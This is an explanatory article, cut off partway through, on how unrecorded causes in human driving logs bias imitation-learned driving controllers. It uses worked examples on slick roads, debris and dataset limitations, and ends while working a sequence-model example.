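# Learning to drive safely from human data that omits what the drivers were responding to

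## What driving logs record and what drivers respond to

Imitation learning trains a controller on examples of someone else doing the task. In automated driving, the controller is the software that steers, accelerates and brakes, and the examples usually come from driving logs, which record a car's surroundings and its human driver's actions over time. No log records everything the driver perceived. A driver may have slowed because the road felt slippery, a horn sounded, or the car ahead showed its brake lights, and the log may record the slowing but not the reason.

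Sometimes a driver's reason for a manoeuvre is missing from the log and also affects how dangerous the manoeuvre is. Statisticians call such a reason a hidden or unobserved confounder. Statistics from the log can then make the manoeuvre look safer than it is for a controller that cannot perceive the reason either. Engineers also use these logs to simulate traffic and to calculate whether a proposed action is safe enough to carry out, so the error can affect those uses as well as controllers that copy human driving. Most of the evidence about this error comes from theory or simulation.

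### How a controller learns from recorded drivers

A log entry has a state and an action. The state, X, is what the log records about the situation, such as the car's speed, the lane layout and the positions of other vehicles. The action, A, is what the driver did, such as braking or changing lane, and X' is the recorded state that followed. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, at 100 km/h with 30 metres to the car ahead, a policy might give a probability of 0.8 to holding speed and 0.2 to braking gently. The behaviour policy is the rule by which the recorded drivers chose their actions, and it is usually unknown.

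Behaviour cloning treats imitation as prediction. It trains a program on many pairs of X and A until the program's actions match the recorded ones. If drivers braked on 70 of 100 occasions when a pedestrian stood at a crossing, a perfect clone also brakes on 70 of 100. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the drivers' aims. It searches for a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, under which the recorded driving scores higher than the alternatives, and then trains a controller to maximise that score. If drivers leave cyclists plenty of room, the method might infer a heavy penalty on small gaps.

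Both methods rest on an assumption that Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, make explicit: the expert acted on the same information that the learner receives. Suppose instead that the drivers also responded to a hidden variable W, a condition missing from the log and from the controller's inputs. Their behaviour policy was then π_b(A | X, W), and a perfect clone reproduces only its average over the hidden conditions:

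π(A | X) = Σ_W P(W | X) · π_b(A | X, W)

Suppose drivers in the same recorded situation overtook on 40 of 100 occasions when the road was dry and never when it was icy. If the log holds equal numbers of dry and icy moments but omits road friction, the clone overtakes on 20 of 100 occasions, on dry and icy roads alike. Inverse reinforcement learning makes a different error on such a log, inferring a preference for driving slowly from careful driving on ice.

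A cue can be hidden from one set of sensors and visible to another. Etesami and Geiger (2020), in *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, distinguish the demonstrator's own senses, the equipment that observes the demonstrator, and the sensors of the controller being trained. For example, a drone may miss an indicator light that the drivers below it responded to and that an automated car's camera could also detect. The controller could then detect the light, but its training data would not show how drivers responded to it.

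In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) used a motion-prediction network called MTR as a planner. They trained it on about 487,000 scenes from Waymo's logs to predict the next eight seconds from one second of history. They also built a version that adds reinforcement learning in a simulator, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) worked entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator, and trained their planner on around 500,000 samples of driving by a rule-based program. Because the program is not human, the results are limited as evidence about people. But they allow a clearer diagnosis, since the researchers can inspect the program's rules and compare its information with the planner's.

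### What five datasets hold

highD comes from drone video. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, hovered a camera beside motorways near Cologne and extracted every vehicle's track from the footage. At that height drivers hardly notice the drone, so they behave as they would on any other day, and no vehicle hides another. The files list lanes, traffic signs and speed limits, each vehicle's size and class, and its speed, acceleration, lane position and neighbours in every frame. Nothing in the format describes a vehicle's lights, a sound, the grip of the road, the driver, or the place the driver was heading for.

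The highD team flew its drones only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The team's own requirements for safety-validation data include coverage of all environmental conditions, and it concedes that drones do poorly at this. Flying only in fair weather has the advantage of keeping a hidden variable nearly constant, although most of the flights took place in winter, when a sunny road can be damp or frozen. The disadvantage is that nobody can learn from highD how drivers adapt to rain, and a controller trained on it has no examples to follow when it rains.

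Logs can also obscure the driver's actions. highD records a car's acceleration, which depends on both the pedals and the road surface. A driver who braked hard on ice would look in the data like one who slowed gently.

Waymo's Open Motion dataset comes from sensors on the company's own cars. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng et al., 2021) describes each road user as a box with a position, heading, size and velocity, sampled ten times a second, on a map that includes crosswalks, stop signs and the states of traffic signals. In this format, a pedestrian who stands still and waves a car through appears only as a stationary box. None of the fields outlined in the current documentation, Waymo's *Motion* page, describes vehicle lamps, sound, road friction or a driver's condition.

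Later releases have narrowed some gaps. Waymo added lidar (laser range measurements) in March 2023, camera embeddings in March 2024 and routes in October 2025. The embeddings are numerical summaries that a pre-trained network computes from the camera images, and they might contain some information about a brake lamp, a wet road or a raised hand. Both the lidar and the embeddings cover only the first second of each nine-second window. The routes are examples of valid paths for Waymo's own car and don't show where anyone else was going.

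A dataset can have a field for a cue and still fail to record it correctly. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, a 2025 paper, documents three faults in the dataset's signal data: some signals are marked but have no state, some are omitted, and some have the wrong state. The drivers in those scenes responded to the real light, so it is effectively a hidden variable for anyone who learns from the affected scenes.

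Waymo describes the dataset's segments as an "unlabeled mixture" of manual and automated driving, so a program that copies Waymo's own car partly copies other software. Ettinger and colleagues selected the scenes for interactions such as merges, unprotected turns and hard accelerations, so event frequencies in the dataset do not carry over directly to ordinary traffic. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) adds that the data come from different times and places, so road and light conditions may vary from scene to scene with no field to mark the change.

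nuPlan is a more deliberate record of people at the wheel. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), its drivers operated the cars by hand, because a planner trained on mixed data might pick up less desirable habits from automated driving, and they followed a known route from a set start to a goal. *NuPlan* (2021), the project's earlier paper, lists steering inputs among the recorded data, so part of the action comes from the controls themselves. It also mentions local habits: Pittsburgh has its own order of precedence for left turns, and Boston's drivers like to double-park. A newcomer could watch many hours of Pittsburgh traffic on a map and mistake such a custom for individual boldness.

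*Argoverse 2* (2023) describes a forecasting set of scenarios from a self-driving fleet. Each scenario contains only a local vector map and 11 seconds of trajectories, according to the survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Waymo's End-to-End Driving dataset, first released in March 2025, instead provides camera data with high-level driving commands, according to Waymo's description of its datasets.

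| Dataset | Origin and size | What the record holds | Documented limits | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | Drone video, German motorways; 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles | Tracks, accelerations, lanes, signs, speed limits | No vehicle lights; fair weather and daytime only | Krajewski and colleagues; Etesami and Geiger |
| Waymo Open Motion | Waymo's cars, six US cities; 574 hours | Boxes, velocities, map, signal states; lidar and camera embeddings for one second per window; routes for Waymo's car | Some signal states absent or wrong; manual and automated driving unseparated | Ettinger and colleagues; Waymo |
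| nuPlan | Cars driven by hand in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore; 1,282 hours | Tracks, map, steering inputs, scenario tags; traffic-light states inferred afterwards | Released sensor data cover 128 hours | *Towards learning-based planning*; *NuPlan* |
| Argoverse 2 forecasting | Self-driving fleet; 250,000 scenarios | Trajectories and a local vector map | Each scenario lasts 11 seconds | *Argoverse 2*; *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* |
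| Waymo End-to-End | Cameras; 2,037 training runs after an update in April 2025 | Camera data and high-level commands | Images carry no sound | Waymo; Waymo |

Images can show lamps, gestures, and the look of the road surface, if the learner can extract them. They are less useful for judging friction, since black ice can look like wet asphalt, and they don't capture the sound of a horn. The driver's own condition is the hardest cue to find in public data. Krajewski and colleagues mention the American SHRP 2 study, in which some 3,150 volunteers drove with cameras that also filmed the driver, but in 2018 those data were not freely available to the public.

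A log can also contain information the driver didn't have. Waymo's labelling software runs after the drive and uses both earlier and later frames to refine each object's box, so the recorded state may locate a half-hidden cyclist more precisely than the driver could. This extra precision is not a hidden variable, but it means that X is not just a subset of what the driver saw.

### Which omissions matter

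Some omissions are harmless. Telling which ones requires a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. For one moment of driving, the diagram has four variables: the recorded situation X, the driver's action A, the next state X', and W, which the log omits. An arrow runs from X to A because drivers respond to the recorded situation. Arrows also run from X and A to X' because the next state depends on the current situation and the driver's action. W may have an arrow to A, X', or both.

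The logged statistics, P(X' | X, A), describe what followed in the log when drivers in state X took action A. P(X' | X, do(A)) describes what would follow if something outside the drivers' own reasoning set the action to A. In the diagram, do(A) erases every arrow into A and leaves the other arrows alone. A controller that cannot perceive W cannot respond to it, so P(X' | X, do(A)) gives the deployment statistics, which are the frequencies the controller will encounter.

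*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) uses a camera that detects objects to illustrate why correlation must be distinguished from causation. Detection quality correlates with the brightness of the scene, but correlation is symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable affects the other. Interventions do, because dimming the scene makes detection worse, while degrading the detector leaves the brightness unchanged. The paper also uses weather as an example of a common cause, a variable that affects two others and makes them correlate even where neither affects the other.

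Sometimes W influences only the action. A destination, for example, determines whether the driver turns left or right at a junction, but once the driver has turned left, the physics of the turn does not depend on the destination. Then P(X' | X, A, W) = P(X' | X, A), and the logged and deployment statistics agree. The drivers' behaviour looks more random than it was. A clone without a route picks its turns in the logged proportions, so it will get lost, but it will not be more dangerous at any given turn.

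Careless training can cause errors even in this benign case. Suppose that at a fork half the drivers steer 10 degrees left and half steer 10 degrees right. A clone trained to output a single angle that minimises squared error will output the mean, zero degrees, and head for the divider. A model that represents both options and samples from them in the drivers' proportions will take one branch or the other.

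Now suppose W influences only the outcome. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) gives the example of a child who runs out from behind a large bus, too late for the car to stop. If no driver could have perceived the child, then among drivers in the same recorded state, those who kept their speed met a hidden child as often as those who slowed, so P(W | X, A) = P(W | X). The log does not show which buses have a child behind them, but it gives the right average risk of each action, as long as it is large enough to contain such rare events and the controller drives in similar places. This holds even if drivers slow down beside every bus, because the bus is part of X.

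The case changes if some drivers could see more than the log records. A lorry driver may see over an obstacle, and another driver may notice feet beneath the bus. These drivers brake, and the log records the braking but not its cause. Dangerous moments are therefore rarer among the entries where drivers kept their speed than they are on the street. The unrecorded hazard W now affects both the driver's action A and what happens next, X'. This makes W a hidden confounder, so the logged statistics differ from those in deployment.

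Road friction also affects both whether a driver attempts a manoeuvre and whether it succeeds. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the brake light of the car ahead influences both the following driver's acceleration and how well that acceleration turns out, but the drone overhead records only speeds and positions. Omitting the brake light would be harmless if it affected the outcome only through the driver's acceleration.

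*PlanT 2.0* reports a simulated case from CARLA. On some rural roads, oncoming vehicles stray into the planner's lane while a fence on the right limits how far it can move over. The rule-based teacher took the fence into account and left less room for the oncoming traffic. The planner's inputs did not include fences, so it copied the manoeuvre without the information that had shaped it. Gerstenecker and colleagues observed repeated collisions along the fence.

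Which of these classes a cue belongs to depends on what X already contains and on what the controller will be able to perceive. Once the car ahead has begun to slow, its brake lamp adds little to a precise measurement of that car, but in the half second before, the lamp may be the only sign that it is about to slow. Omitting a driver's destination is harmless unless the destination is correlated with something that affects risk, such as how well the driver knows a junction. For example, someone who drives home through the same blind turn every evening may take it fast for reasons that don't apply to a visitor or a controller.

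### When the log has the cue and the learner uses the wrong one

A clone can also fail when the data omit nothing relevant. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, repeat an example from earlier work in which a program learns to brake from video taken at the driver's seat. The video shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program does very well on the recorded data because the light predicts braking almost perfectly, but it fails on the road because it brakes in response to the light and responds too little to pedestrians and other cars. In this failure, called causal confusion, the recorded data contain the cue the driver responded to, but the learner relies on another cue that is only correlated with it. Pfrommer and colleagues distinguish this from the case in which a driver hears honking that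 the learner's visual sensors cannot detect.

Covering the dashboard light improves the program's driving by removing a misleading input, but a program that cannot hear the horn needs an input it lacks. Pfrommer and colleagues automate the removal of misleading inputs. They vary the state in which demonstrations begin, test statistically which observations could have influenced the expert's actions, and mask the rest. Under their assumptions, the procedure never masks an observation the expert used. It handles only distractions that were recorded, and they tested it on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with an arm.

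The copycat problem is a common form of causal confusion in driving, in which the misleading cue is the car's own recent motion. Cars mostly continue what they were doing, so a program can score well on logs by extending the last second of movement. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that a plain neural network given the car's own state could outscore much more elaborate planners on such tests. To expose this shortcut, they keep the recorded first second of a Waymo scene and search the lane map for other destinations the car could reasonably have reached by turning, changing lane or going straight. A planner that only extends its past motion will give much the same answer for each destination.

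Gerstenecker and colleagues found the same sort of shortcut in their planner when they altered its inputs one at a time. To pass a construction site, the planner had to pull into the oncoming lane. The teacher began to turn out only when that lane was free, so in the training data the road was always clear when the car was at an angle. The researchers placed the planner in four such scenarios with traffic approaching and rotated the car by hand. At around 10 to 15 degrees, the planner's predicted speed jumped to that of normal driving, even though its inputs still included the oncoming vehicles.

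Causal confusion and hidden variables are harder to separate in a trained network than in theory, because a network is more likely to learn a shortcut when a cue is missing. If the log omits a horn, the driver's first touch of the brake is the best available evidence that it sounded, so relying on recent braking helps the learner predict what the driver does next. When the learner drives by itself, its recent braking comes from its own decisions and is no longer evidence of a horn.

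*PlanT 2.0* reports that giving the planner its own current speed lowered performance in preliminary experiments, and attributes the drop to causal confusion. The planner therefore does not receive its speed as an input, and it appears to use the speed limit as a proxy. In a test with a crossing pedestrian at limits of 50, 100 and 120 km/h, its planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian as the limit rose.

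## How a hidden variable makes dangerous actions look safe

Better training might stop a planner from using the speed limit as a proxy for its own speed, but even perfect training would not remove the error caused by a hidden confounder. A program can reproduce every frequency in a driving log exactly and still mispredict what will happen when it acts, because its actions will not depend on the hidden variable W as the drivers' actions did. Jing and Nakahira express this difference as two averages over W. Wang, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, had earlier given the same two formulas, with the example of a driver who brakes on ice that the car's sensors don't detect.

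### Two averages over the hidden variable

Take all the log entries that share a recorded state X and an action A. Some come from dry roads and some from icy ones, in the proportions P(W | X, A). The frequency of the next state X' among these entries is therefore

P(X' | X, A) = Σ_W P(W | X, A) · P(X' | X, A, W)

The proportions depend on how the drivers behaved. Bayes' rule converts the probability of an action under a condition into the probability of the condition given the action:

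P(W | X, A) = P(W | X) · π_b(A | X, W) / π_b(A | X)

Here π_b(A | X) is the overall rate at which drivers took the action in that recorded state. Putting this into the previous formula gives the logged statistics:

P(X' | X, A) = [Σ_W P(W | X) · π_b(A | X, W) · P(X' | X, A, W)] / [Σ_W P(W | X) · π_b(A | X, W)]

How often a hidden condition appears in the logged record of an action depends on how often the condition occurs and how likely drivers were to take the action under it. If nobody overtakes on ice, the record of overtaking contains no examples on ice, however common ice is.

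A controller that cannot perceive W meets each condition as often as the condition occurs in state X, whichever action it chooses. The deployment statistics are therefore

P(X' | X, do(A)) = Σ_W P(W | X) · P(X' | X, A, W)

Both formulas contain the same physics, P(X' | X, A, W), and the same frequencies of dry and icy roads, P(W | X). They differ only in the factor for the drivers' choices. Jing and Nakahira call the resulting change in statistics "spurious" because it appears even when the controller drives the same car on the same streets in the same weather as the people in the log. Moving the controller to a snowier city would create a separate problem by changing P(W | X) as well. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, treat the two problems together because they often occur together.

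The deployment formula assumes that W depends only on the current recorded state, not on earlier states, actions or hidden conditions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, call such a variable "memoryless". Without this assumption, P(W | X) could depend on who had been driving, since earlier actions can affect which conditions a car meets later. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) describes the assumption as the most common in previous work, but describes hidden variables with memory as more appropriate in many real applications. Ice, for example, lasts longer than one time step. The assumption causes no problem in the worked example below, which involves a single decision and fixes the frequency of each condition.

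### When the averages agree

Subtracting one formula from the other and rearranging gives the error of the logged statistics:

P(X' | X, A) − P(X' | X, do(A)) = Cov_W[π_b(A | X, W), P(X' | X, A, W)] / π_b(A | X)

Cov_W is the covariance over the hidden conditions, each weighted by its frequency P(W | X). It is positive if drivers tended to take the action under the conditions that made X' more likely, and negative if they tended to avoid it then.

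The covariance is zero for both kinds of harmless omission. If no driver could have perceived the child behind the bus, π_b(A | X, W) is the same for every W. If W is the driver's destination, P(X' | X, A, W) is the same for every W instead. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call agreement between logged and deployment statistics causal consistency, and require it for rewards as well as next states. When W has only two values, the logged and deployment statistics for an action agree only if W does not affect the choice or does not affect the outcome. With three or more values, the effects can also cancel by coincidence, though this is not safe to assume.

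Because the formula divides by π_b(A | X), the error can be much larger for rare actions. If drivers take an action 90% of the time, a hidden condition can count for at most about 1.1 times its true share in the logged statistics. If they take it 1% of the time, the condition can count for up to 100 times its share. A log is therefore most reliable for actions that nearly every driver takes in a given state, and least reliable for unusual manoeuvres. Bruns-Smith and Zhou conclude that the bias can be arbitrarily large unless something limits how strongly the drivers' choices depend on the hidden variable.

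### A road that is slick half the time

Jing and Nakahira give a small numerical example in an appendix. Its variables are abstract, but they can describe a road that is dry (W = 0) or slick (W = 1), each half the time. The log doesn't record the road's condition. A driver can slow down (A = 0) or keep speed (A = 1). The car starts safe (X = 0) and either stays safe or fails permanently (X' = 1).

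| | Dry road | Slick road |
|---|---|---|
| How often the condition occurs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that drivers keep speed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of staying safe when slowing down | 0.9 | 1 |
| Probability of staying safe when keeping speed | 1 | 0.1 |

Imagine 1,000 such moments, 500 on a dry road and 500 on a slick one. On the dry road, drivers keep their speed 250 times and stay safe every time. They slow down the other 250 times and stay safe 225 times. On the slick road, they slow down all 500 times and stay safe every time.

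Without the column headings, the log has 250 entries for keeping speed, all safe, and 750 for slowing down, 725 of them safe. The logged safe rate is 1.00 for keeping speed and 0.967 for slowing down, so anyone who ranked the actions by these rates would choose to keep speed.

If a controller cannot tell a slick road from a dry one, keeping speed is safe with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Slowing down is much safer, with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. Jing and Nakahira calculate only the two rates for keeping speed, 1.00 and 0.55. Calculating the rates for slowing down from their probabilities shows that the ranking reverses.

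| Action | Logged safe rate | Safe rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Slow down | 0.967 | 0.95 |

Even if nine roads in ten were slick, the logged safety rate for keeping speed would still be 1.00, because every entry for keeping speed would come from a dry road. A controller that always kept speed would stay safe with probability only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

The example also lacks overlap, the condition that drivers took every relevant action with some nonzero probability under every hidden condition. Nobody in the log kept speed on a slick road. Adding a column for the road surface would reveal this gap but not fill it, because the 0.1 in the table describes a case that never appears in the log. Bruns-Smith and Zhou derive a correction formula that multiplies each logged outcome by π_b(A | X) / π_b(A | X, W). For keeping speed on a dry road, the factor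 is 0.25 / 0.5, so the corrected safe rate is 0.50, while the true rate is 0.55. The missing 0.05 comes from cars that keep speed on a slick road safely, and reweighting can't recover it because the log contains no such cars.

### The risks for four ways of driving

The same probabilities give the risk of failure in one step for anyone choosing an action in this state. These risks are calculated from the numbers in Jing and Nakahira's paper, which does not report them.

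| Who chooses the action | Keeps speed on a dry road | Keeps speed on a slick road | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human drivers, who perceive the surface | 50% | 0% | 2.5% |
| The best controller that cannot perceive it | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| A clone that matches the recorded action frequencies | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| A controller that picks the action with the best logged safe rate | 100% | 100% | 45% |

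The human drivers fail only when they slow down on a dry road, which accounts for a quarter of all moments and goes wrong one time in ten. The best controller without access to W always slows down, so it spends twice as much time in that situation. The rise from 2.5% to 5% is the cost of missing information. No amount of cleverness with this log could remove it, since a controller that receives the same input on both surfaces must treat them alike. (A driver who used the information perfectly would keep speed on dry roads, slow down on slick ones and never fail. The human drivers in the example are careful but not ideal.)

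The rise from 5% to 45% has a different cause. Whoever built the controller at 45% treated logged statistics as deployment statistics. That controller has exactly the same inputs as the one at 5%, so this part of the loss is avoidable in principle.

The clone's risk is 15% because it copies the drivers without estimating which action is safer. Like the clone that overtakes on icy roads, it applies the drivers' average rate, here 25%, on both surfaces. Keeping speed on slick roads accounts for 11.25 percentage points of its risk, and slowing down on dry roads for the other 3.75.

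A test computed from the log would not reveal the clone's problem. Suppose an engineer estimates the clone's safety by weighting each action's logged safe rate by how often the clone takes that action. This gives 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.75 × 0.967 = 0.975, or a 2.5% risk of failure, which is the human drivers' own failure rate and only one sixth of the clone's actual risk. The same calculation gives a predicted failure risk of zero for the controller that always keeps speed.

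How much of the total loss comes from missing information and how much from misreading the data depends on the situation. Ruan and colleagues give an example in which all of it comes from missing information. A hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an expert who can see it always earns a reward of 1 by choosing the opposite value. An imitator picks each action half the time and averages 0.5. The logged reward for both actions is 1, twice what either would earn the imitator on average, but correcting this would not help, because every rule that ignores the hidden variable also averages 0.5. The road example has a safe fallback, so reading the data correctly would prevent most of the harm.

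Ruan and colleagues also prove a general result for the case in which a hidden variable may influence the action, the next state and the reward together. For any log in which every combination of events has nonzero probability, and for any policy a learner might adopt, some possible world would produce the same log but make the policy do worse than the expert. The log alone therefore can't guarantee that a policy will match the expert, though the theorem doesn't imply that the actual world is one in which the policy does worse.

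### Why a larger log gives the same answer

Here, a larger sample brings the estimate closer to P(X' | X, A), which is the wrong quantity. With 250 safe outcomes in 250 attempts at keeping speed, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the log held a million recorded moments instead of a thousand, it would include 250,000 such attempts, and the limit would fall to about 0.0012%. The engineer would be more confident that keeping speed is safe, but its true failure rate in deployment would still be 45%.

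Checking the estimate against held-out entries would not help either, because the same drivers produced them under the same conditions. Keeping speed was always safe for those drivers, so the check would confirm the estimate that it is always safe.

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, explain the difficulty with two "worlds" that would produce identical data but have different best actions. We can construct two such worlds for the driving example. In the first, the road is slick half the time and everything is as in the table above. In the second, there is no hidden variable. Drivers keep speed on a random quarter of occasions and slow down on the rest. Keeping speed is always safe, and slowing down fails one time in thirty. Both worlds produce 250 safe entries for keeping speed and 725 safe entries out of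 750 for slowing down, but the best action is to slow down in the first world and to keep speed in the second.

The deployment safe rate is not identifiable from this log, because even an infinite number of entries would fit both worlds. More generally, Liao and colleagues note that the effect of an action usually cannot be computed from confounded data without further causal assumptions or auxiliary information. Someone who knew that the drivers were responding to the road surface could rule out the world without slick roads, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the log.

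This also limits the usual ways of estimating a program's uncertainty. Pace and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. They add delphic uncertainty, which is the variation among models that all fit the log but make different assumptions about the hidden variable. A larger log removes epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty. A common precaution is to train several networks on the same log and distrust the result where their estimates differ. In the road example, networks that simply estimate the logged safe rate would all converge on 1.00 for keeping speed, so their agreement would be no evidence of safety. Pace and colleagues tested their remedy on medical data, not on driving.

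### When the error runs towards optimism

Careful drivers take a risky action mainly when the conditions make it safe. The covariance between choosing the action and staying safe is therefore positive, and the logged safe rate is higher than it would be if drivers took the action regardless of conditions. Careless drivers would leave a more informative log, but they would have more accidents.

The road example can show how much this depends on the drivers' care. Suppose everything stays the same except that drivers sometimes keep speed on slick roads too. The safe rates in deployment remain 0.55 for keeping speed and 0.95 for slowing down, whatever the drivers do. The logged rates change as follows (again by arithmetic):

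| Share of slick-road moments in which drivers keep speed | Logged safe rate, keep speed | Logged safe rate, slow down |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.967 |
| 2% | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.964 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.960 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.950 |

The reversed ranking disappears once drivers keep speed in about 2% of slick-road moments, because the resulting crashes pull the logged safe rate for keeping speed below the rate for slowing down. The overestimate persists much longer. Even when drivers keep speed in 10% of those moments, keeping speed still looks 30 percentage points safer than it is. A controller that simply picks the action with the highest logged safe rate would then choose correctly. But a controller that accepts any action with a logged safe rate of at least 0.8, perhaps because it also has to make progress, would accept keeping speed, which fails nearly half the time.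 A safety certificate applies a similar test to each proposed action, so it can make the same error.

If drivers keep speed on 50% of slick roads, the same share as on dry ones, their choice no longer depends on W, so the logged and deployment rates agree. Above 50%, the logs understate the safety of keeping speed instead of overstating it. If drivers kept speed on every slick road and on half of the dry ones, the logged safe rate would be 0.40, lower than the true 0.55. There is no obvious reason for drivers to behave this way on ice, but pessimistic errors are easy to find for actions that people take in response to danger.

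### When the error runs towards pessimism

Wang and colleagues point out that icy roads can lead to both braking and accidents, so confounded data leave it unclear whether braking causes accidents. The relevant comparison is between the same action under different conditions. Hard braking in response to a hazard may end in a crash more often than hard braking on an empty road, even when it is the best available response.

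Suppose there is debris on the road in 100 of 1,000 otherwise identical moments, and the log does not record it. Drivers brake hard in all 100 of those moments. They also brake hard in 100 of the 900 clear moments, for example to avoid missing an exit. On a clear road, braking and keeping speed are both always safe. When there is debris, braking is safe 80% of the time and keeping speed always ends in a crash.

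The log then contains 200 cases of hard braking with 20 crashes, a safe rate of 0.90, and 800 cases of keeping speed with no crashes, a safe rate of 1.00. For a controller that cannot detect the debris, the true rates are 0.98 for braking and 0.90 for keeping speed. Drivers braked whenever there was debris and never kept speed into it, so the log makes braking look more dangerous than it is and keeping speed look safer.

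In this case, a pessimistic error adds risk rather than a margin of safety. It makes the protective action look bad, which pushes a controller towards keeping speed and raises the risk of a crash from 2% to 10%.

Jing and Nakahira's abstract example does not show this pattern for slowing down, because its numbers make slowing down safer on the slick road than on the dry one. That would be odd on a real road, although drivers behind might conceivably leave more room when it is slick. Swapping the two values, so that slowing down is always safe on a dry road and safe 90% of the time on a slick one, changes the logged safe rate for slowing down to 0.933, while the true rate stays at 0.95. Keeping speed would still have a logged safe rate of 1.00, so the dangerous action would look safer by a wider margin than before.

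A controller that learns from logged driving can also overestimate one action's effect and underestimate another's in the same state. Jing and Nakahira built a simple driving simulation in which slipperiness reduces the effect of the brakes. The simulated drivers perceive the slipperiness and brake harder on slipperier roads. On some stretches the slipperiness is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a fast car on one such stretch with a low speed limit, their published probabilities imply that drivers brake gently 20% of the time when the slipperiness is 0 and 5% of the time when it is 1, so four out of five logged cases of gentle braking come from the better surface. The average speed reduction logged for gentle braking works out to 0.87 units, but a controller that cannot perceive the surface would get 0.67. Full braking mostly comes from the worse surface, so it appears to reduce speed by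 2.29 units when the true average is 2.5.

Real traffic data show an association that could mislead a learner in this way. Arora and Li (2026), in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, found that roads with a higher rate of hard braking, measured through Android Auto, have a significantly higher crash risk. They suggest using hard braking as an early measure of which roads are dangerous, which is a sensible use of the correlation, but it does not follow that drivers on those roads should brake less. The study compares stretches of road, not actions in the same recorded state, so it does not measure the size of the bias for any controller.

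## When the hidden condition persists: what a controller can infer from history

A controller making a single decision with no information about the road surface can do no better than average over dry and icy roads. But most trips involve many decisions, and a road that is icy now will probably still be icy in a minute. If the car slows less than expected each time the controller brakes, the road is probably slippery, and the controller can adjust its driving even though no sensor measures friction.

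The natural way to use this is to train a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a series from the earlier ones, on whole trips instead of single moments. The controller can then remember past states and actions, but it can also fail in a new way. As in the earlier example of the horn, it can treat its own braking as evidence of the hidden condition, when only a recorded driver's braking is evidence.

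### Outcomes are evidence, but the controller's own actions are not

Suppose W takes some value at the start of a trip and keeps it until the end. Write X_1, A_1, X_2, A_2 and so on for the states and actions so far. For a trip in the log, Bayes' rule gives

P(W | history) ∝ P(W) · Π_i π_b(A_i | X_i, W) · P(X_{i+1} | X_i, A_i, W)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values for the different conditions need rescaling to add up to 1. Π_i multiplies the terms for all past steps. The evidence from each step is how likely a driver who perceived W was to choose that action and how likely the result was under W.

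When the controller chooses the actions, its choices depend only on the history it has received, so they carry no further information about W. The correct calculation treats each past action as do(A_i) and leaves out the behaviour policy:

P(W | history, own actions) ∝ P(W) · Π_i P(X_{i+1} | X_i, A_i, W)

The controller still has to remember its own actions, because a small drop in speed suggests ice after hard braking but not after a light touch of the brake. Other people's actions also remain evidence. If every car ahead is crawling, the recorded state shows it, and that is a good reason to suspect ice. If a human drove the first ten minutes and then handed over the wheel, that person's actions would be evidence too. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, point out that training on logs in effect assumes such a handover at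 every step, as if the expert had taken all the actions so far.

This mistake matters less when W is a destination or a personal driving style, which affects the driver's actions but not their physical results. The outcome terms are the same for every W, so the controller can never infer W from its own trip. If a sequence model drifts into the left-turn lane by chance and treats this as evidence of a left-hand destination, it will turn left. The two formulas imply that it will reproduce the drivers' mix of whole trips, since each recorded driver also had one destination and acted consistently with it. The mistake is dangerous when W also affects outcomes, as friction does.

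### Braking once by chance

Suppose one trip in five is icy and the log does not record which. At one kind of bend, drivers brake early 95% of the time on ice and 5% of the time on a dry road. The car's response is only weak evidence of ice, because the braking is gentle and the measurements are noisy. After braking, the car slows firmly 40% of the time on ice and 80% on a dry road.

At the first bend, the controller can use only the overall frequency of ice, so it brakes with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. Suppose the road is dry, the controller happens to brake, and the car slows firmly.

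The wrong update treats the braking as if a driver had chosen it. The weight for ice is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.076, and the weight for a dry road is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability of ice therefore rises from 20% to 0.076 / 0.108, or about 70%, even though the car responded as it usually does on a dry road.

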